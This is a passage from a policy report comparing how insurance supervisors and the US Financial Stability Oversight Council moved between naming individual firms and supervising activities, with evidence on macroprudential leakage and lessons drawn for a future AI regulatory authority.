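The official reason for ending the list, given on the IAIS's *Holistic Framework* page, is that the framework offers "a more effective basis" for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Jonathan Dixon, then the association's secretary general, said in 2022 that three years of experience had shown it to be robust. The IAIS designed the framework, so it was partly judging its own work. The FSB consulted the IAIS in both of its reviews, and in its public statements it announced the decisions without comparing how well the two systems detected or reduced risk.

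Insurers also wanted the change. In *Shock absorber*, Jeanmart, writing for the industry's global federation, called for the list to be permanently abolished and described adding requirements only for named companies as fundamentally flawed. The federation had an interest in ending the list, since listed insurers bore costs that their competitors did not. It also complained that the reporting burden was already huge and said supervisors should justify any further requests for data.

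Jeanmart gives good reasons to treat insurers differently from banks. Depositors can empty a bank in days, but policyholders can rarely demand their money all at once. Insurers owe each other relatively little and do not run the payment system. When an insurer fails, supervisors can often transfer its policies to another company or let them run off over many years.

A counterexample is AIG, an American insurer that needed a government rescue in 2008. Its largest problems came from derivatives that insured investors against losses on mortgage securities, and Jeanmart accepts that a few activities can be dangerous on a large scale. This supports watching activities across the sector, but it also shows why supervisors need to know when one company is doing an enormous amount of one of them.

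The IAIS reported in December 2025 that insurers' systemic risk scores remain far below those of banks. This is weak evidence for the framework, because insurance was probably less risky than banking before the framework existed. The scores rose slightly during 2025, according to *Global Insurance Industry Demonstrates Stability Amid Uncertainty* (2026). The experience does show that supervisors from many countries can keep a yearly exercise of this kind going for years. It is unknown whether the exercise would give enough warning of a crisis.

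### Four American companies, then none

The United States has reversed its approach several times. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. The council can put a financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, where it has to meet stricter standards. To do so, two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must find that the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

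The council named four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife. None is still on the list (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). MetLife sued and won in 2016, and the council dropped its appeal after the administration changed. The council voted to remove the other three. One complaint about naming individual companies was that they bore extra costs while their rivals sold the same products without them.

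In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the council adopted an activities-based approach. The council would look for risky products and practices across the financial system, ask existing regulators to deal with them, and consider naming a company only if that failed. In 2023, under President Biden, it removed this order of priority and the main tests a company had to meet before the council could name it. In March 2026, under the second Trump administration, it proposed to restore most of the 2019 version.

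| What the council would have to do before naming a company | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try an activities-based approach first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Show that the benefits justify the costs | Yes | No | Yes, with effects on growth and economic security |
| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress | Yes | No | Yes |
| Find a threat of this size | "Severe damage" to the economy | Could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

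The 2026 proposal would also give companies a chance to avoid being named. After an initial review of a company, the council would identify what the company or its regulators could do about the danger, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days.

The council appears not to have finalized the proposal by early December, so the 2023 version of the guidance probably still applies. At its July meeting, the council discussed the public's comments and agreed to continue work on the text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The official account of the September meeting, republished as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), records votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance.

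The council voted unanimously in both 2023 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023) and 2026. Presidents appoint most of its voting members, so the votes are better evidence of who was in office than of which approach works.

### Why the reversals changed so little

The council designated no company under either version, so these reversals are less useful than they look for comparing firm-level and sector-level supervision. The last company it designated was MetLife, in December 2014, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

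CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) reports that the council's committee for naming companies did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter requires a meeting every quarter. The council explained that it had not selected any company for review. The federal auditors were satisfied that two other committees that met regularly were monitoring risks to the financial system. They suggested changing the charter so that the committee would have to meet only when a company was under detailed review.

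The auditors had also meant to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats to financial stability, but they dropped that question because the council was about to change the guidance again. An AI authority that changed its approach after every election could have the same trouble learning from experience, since each approach might end before anyone had evaluated it.

### The arguments over naming companies

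Supporters of the activities-based approach think it treats competitors equally, because a rule against a dangerous type of short-term borrowing applies to every company that uses it. Existing regulators usually know the products and companies better than the council does, and they can often act without placing a company under a second supervisor. The council wrote in 2019 that it expected to name companies only in rare cases, such as when no regulator had authority over the dangerous activity.

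In 2023 the council argued that a fixed order of steps made it harder to respond to threats from any source. Opponents of the 2026 proposal make a similar case. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other advocacy groups, warns that the proposal would make it harder to designate companies that endanger the financial system. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026) lists insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and private credit firms among those that might escape designation.

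In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise agrees that the proposal would reduce the threat to individual companies, but expects that regulators may examine some activities more closely across the whole market. The firm adds that the council acknowledges its approach can be less precise when several regulators have to cooperate.

The proposal's hardest test may be its comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $400 billion, and supervision by the Federal Reserve would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $500 million a year. If the company has a 1% chance of failing each year, the expected benefit of supervision is $2 billion a year, four times its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected benefit is only $200 million, less than the cost, and the council should leave the company alone.

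The decision then depends on whether the true chance is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and no company has a long enough history to settle that. Estimates also tend to look most reassuring late in a boom, when Crockett thought risk was building up. The council does not plan to require proof that distress is likely, and it would consider benefits it cannot quantify, but a company's lawyers would still have many points to dispute.

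### A council that can mostly only recommend

The activities-based approach depends on other agencies because the council has little power to act directly on an activity. It can share information, raise a concern privately or publish a recommendation to the responsible regulator. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, the text of the 2026 proposal, describes even the council's formal recommendations for stricter standards as "nonbinding". If an activity has no federal regulator, the council can suggest that Congress pass a law.

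The proposal would add one useful step by letting the council notify a regulator of a risk in writing and request a written reply by a certain date. The reply would include the regulator's planned actions, their expected effects and a timetable, but the regulator could still decide to do very little.

The proposal's two definitions also leave a gap. A "risk" to financial stability could do "significant" damage to the economy, while a "threat" could do "severe" damage. The council must find a threat before it names a company. If a company's activities could do significant but not severe damage and its regulator refused to act, the council could not order the regulator to act or name the company.

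The council has an AI working group, which reported at the July meeting, and has held four round tables on AI with private companies. If the group found that most American banks relied on one developer's model to approve payments, the council could not place that developer under Federal Reserve supervision. The law lets it do so only for companies mainly engaged in financial activities. It could instead ask banking regulators to set stricter standards for the banks, or ask Congress for new powers.

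An AI authority would face this problem more often, because it would be looking at hospitals, power companies and many other users whose regulators have their own priorities. It would not need the power to overrule them all. Requiring each regulator to answer a warning publicly within, say, 60 days would at least expose a refusal to act. The authority would need the power to give orders itself when there is an urgent danger at a developer or host that has no other regulator.

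### Do macroprudential measures work?

The better evidence on whether sector-level supervision reduces risk comes from macroprudential measures such as capital buffers and limits on mortgages, which many countries have tightened and loosened over the years. Neither the insurers' framework nor the American council has produced figures on this.

*Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund working paper, combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, macroprudential measures had a statistically significant effect on credit, though its size varied widely by type of measure. The effects on house prices were weaker and less certain. Tightening had a stronger effect than loosening, and the measures also reduced economic activity in the short run.

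This is fairly good evidence that officials can slow lending across a whole market. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent a crisis, because crises are rare and slower lending is only one of the things that might prevent them. The average may also be wrong in either direction. Journals may prefer studies that find an effect, which would make the measures look too strong. But governments often tighten the measures during a boom, when credit is growing quickly anyway, which can make them look too weak.

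The review also found significant evidence of leakage, which means that activity moves to places the measure does not cover.

### How much lending moved outside the rules

The best-known measurement of leakage comes from the United Kingdom. Before the 2008 crisis, British regulators set each bank's minimum capital requirement individually and occasionally changed it. These requirements applied to British banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate companies under British law. They did not apply to foreign banks' branches, which are part of the parent company and follow the capital rules of its home regulator. A branch and a subsidiary could therefore compete for the same British borrower under different rules.

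Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that when regulators raised a bank's capital requirement, the bank lent less. Competing foreign branches then lent more, offsetting about one-third of the reduction.

Two-thirds of the effect remained despite the leakage, which was therefore a reason to improve the rules rather than abandon them. The countercyclical buffer closes this gap by covering every bank that lends in a country, wherever its head office is. But the estimate counts only lending that moved to foreign branches, and total leakage could have been higher if some borrowers also turned to bond markets or lenders abroad. The British requirements were also meant to keep each bank sound, not to slow lending across the country, so a deliberate macroprudential policy might have a different effect.

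Lending can also become harder for supervisors to see when it moves outside banks. Vigna (2026), in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box*, warns that the Federal Reserve has a limited view of private credit, in which investment funds and other companies lend directly to businesses. Banks increasingly lend to these funds. An examiner can find a bank's loan to a fund, but the bank's records don't cover the fund's own borrowers. If those borrowers run into trouble, the bank could still lose money.

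### How far the comparison holds for AI

The one-third figure does not carry over to AI, because AI models differ in what they can do, whereas a loan from a foreign branch was almost as good as one from a British bank. If a new rule made private models stricter about hacking requests, attackers who needed only ordinary help could easily switch to an open-weight model or a foreign developer, and leakage might well exceed a third. Attackers who needed abilities found only in the newest private models would have no substitute until other models gained those abilities.

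Developers also differ from insurers in ways that make it riskier to stop singling out companies. Jeanmart could argue that no conventional insurer endangers the economy by itself, but a single frontier developer might endanger it if someone stole a dangerous model or the developer lost control of one. There are so few frontier developers that an authority could watch the whole sector and still know each large developer well. Insurance supervisors had many more companies to cover and a stronger reason to save effort.

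The harm also takes a different form. Financial supervisors worry mainly about companies running out of money, but an AI developer could be highly profitable while its model helped criminals attack hospitals. Assessing the developer's financial distress would miss that danger. The American council's other ground for naming a company, the nature and scale of its activities, would be a better starting point for AI.

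Insurance supervisors can reasonably collect most of their data once a year, because policies last for years and failures usually unfold slowly. AI capabilities change much faster, so a yearly report on dangerous capabilities could be out of date by the time it appears. A yearly survey might still be enough to track which hospitals depend on which suppliers, since hospitals replace their software more slowly.

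Political reversals are likely to affect AI at least as much as finance. For example, the duty to report each year on AI in critical infrastructure ended when President Biden's executive order was revoked. By contrast, insurance supervisors kept collecting data from individual companies after they dropped the list, and the American council's monitoring committees kept meeting while its guidance changed. Data collection seems to survive a change of policy more easily than the power to single out a company, perhaps because companies have less reason to fight it. Legislators could protect it further by putting the duty to report in a statute and letting the supervisor decide how to use the results.

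An AI authority could also measure leakage while it phased in new rules. The British study was possible because regulators changed the requirements of different banks at different times. If the authority introduced stricter customer checks at half of the model hosts in January and at the other half in July, it could count suspicious requests at both groups in between. A rise at the hosts that had not yet tightened their checks would show how many attackers had moved. The count would miss anyone who had switched to a model on a private machine.
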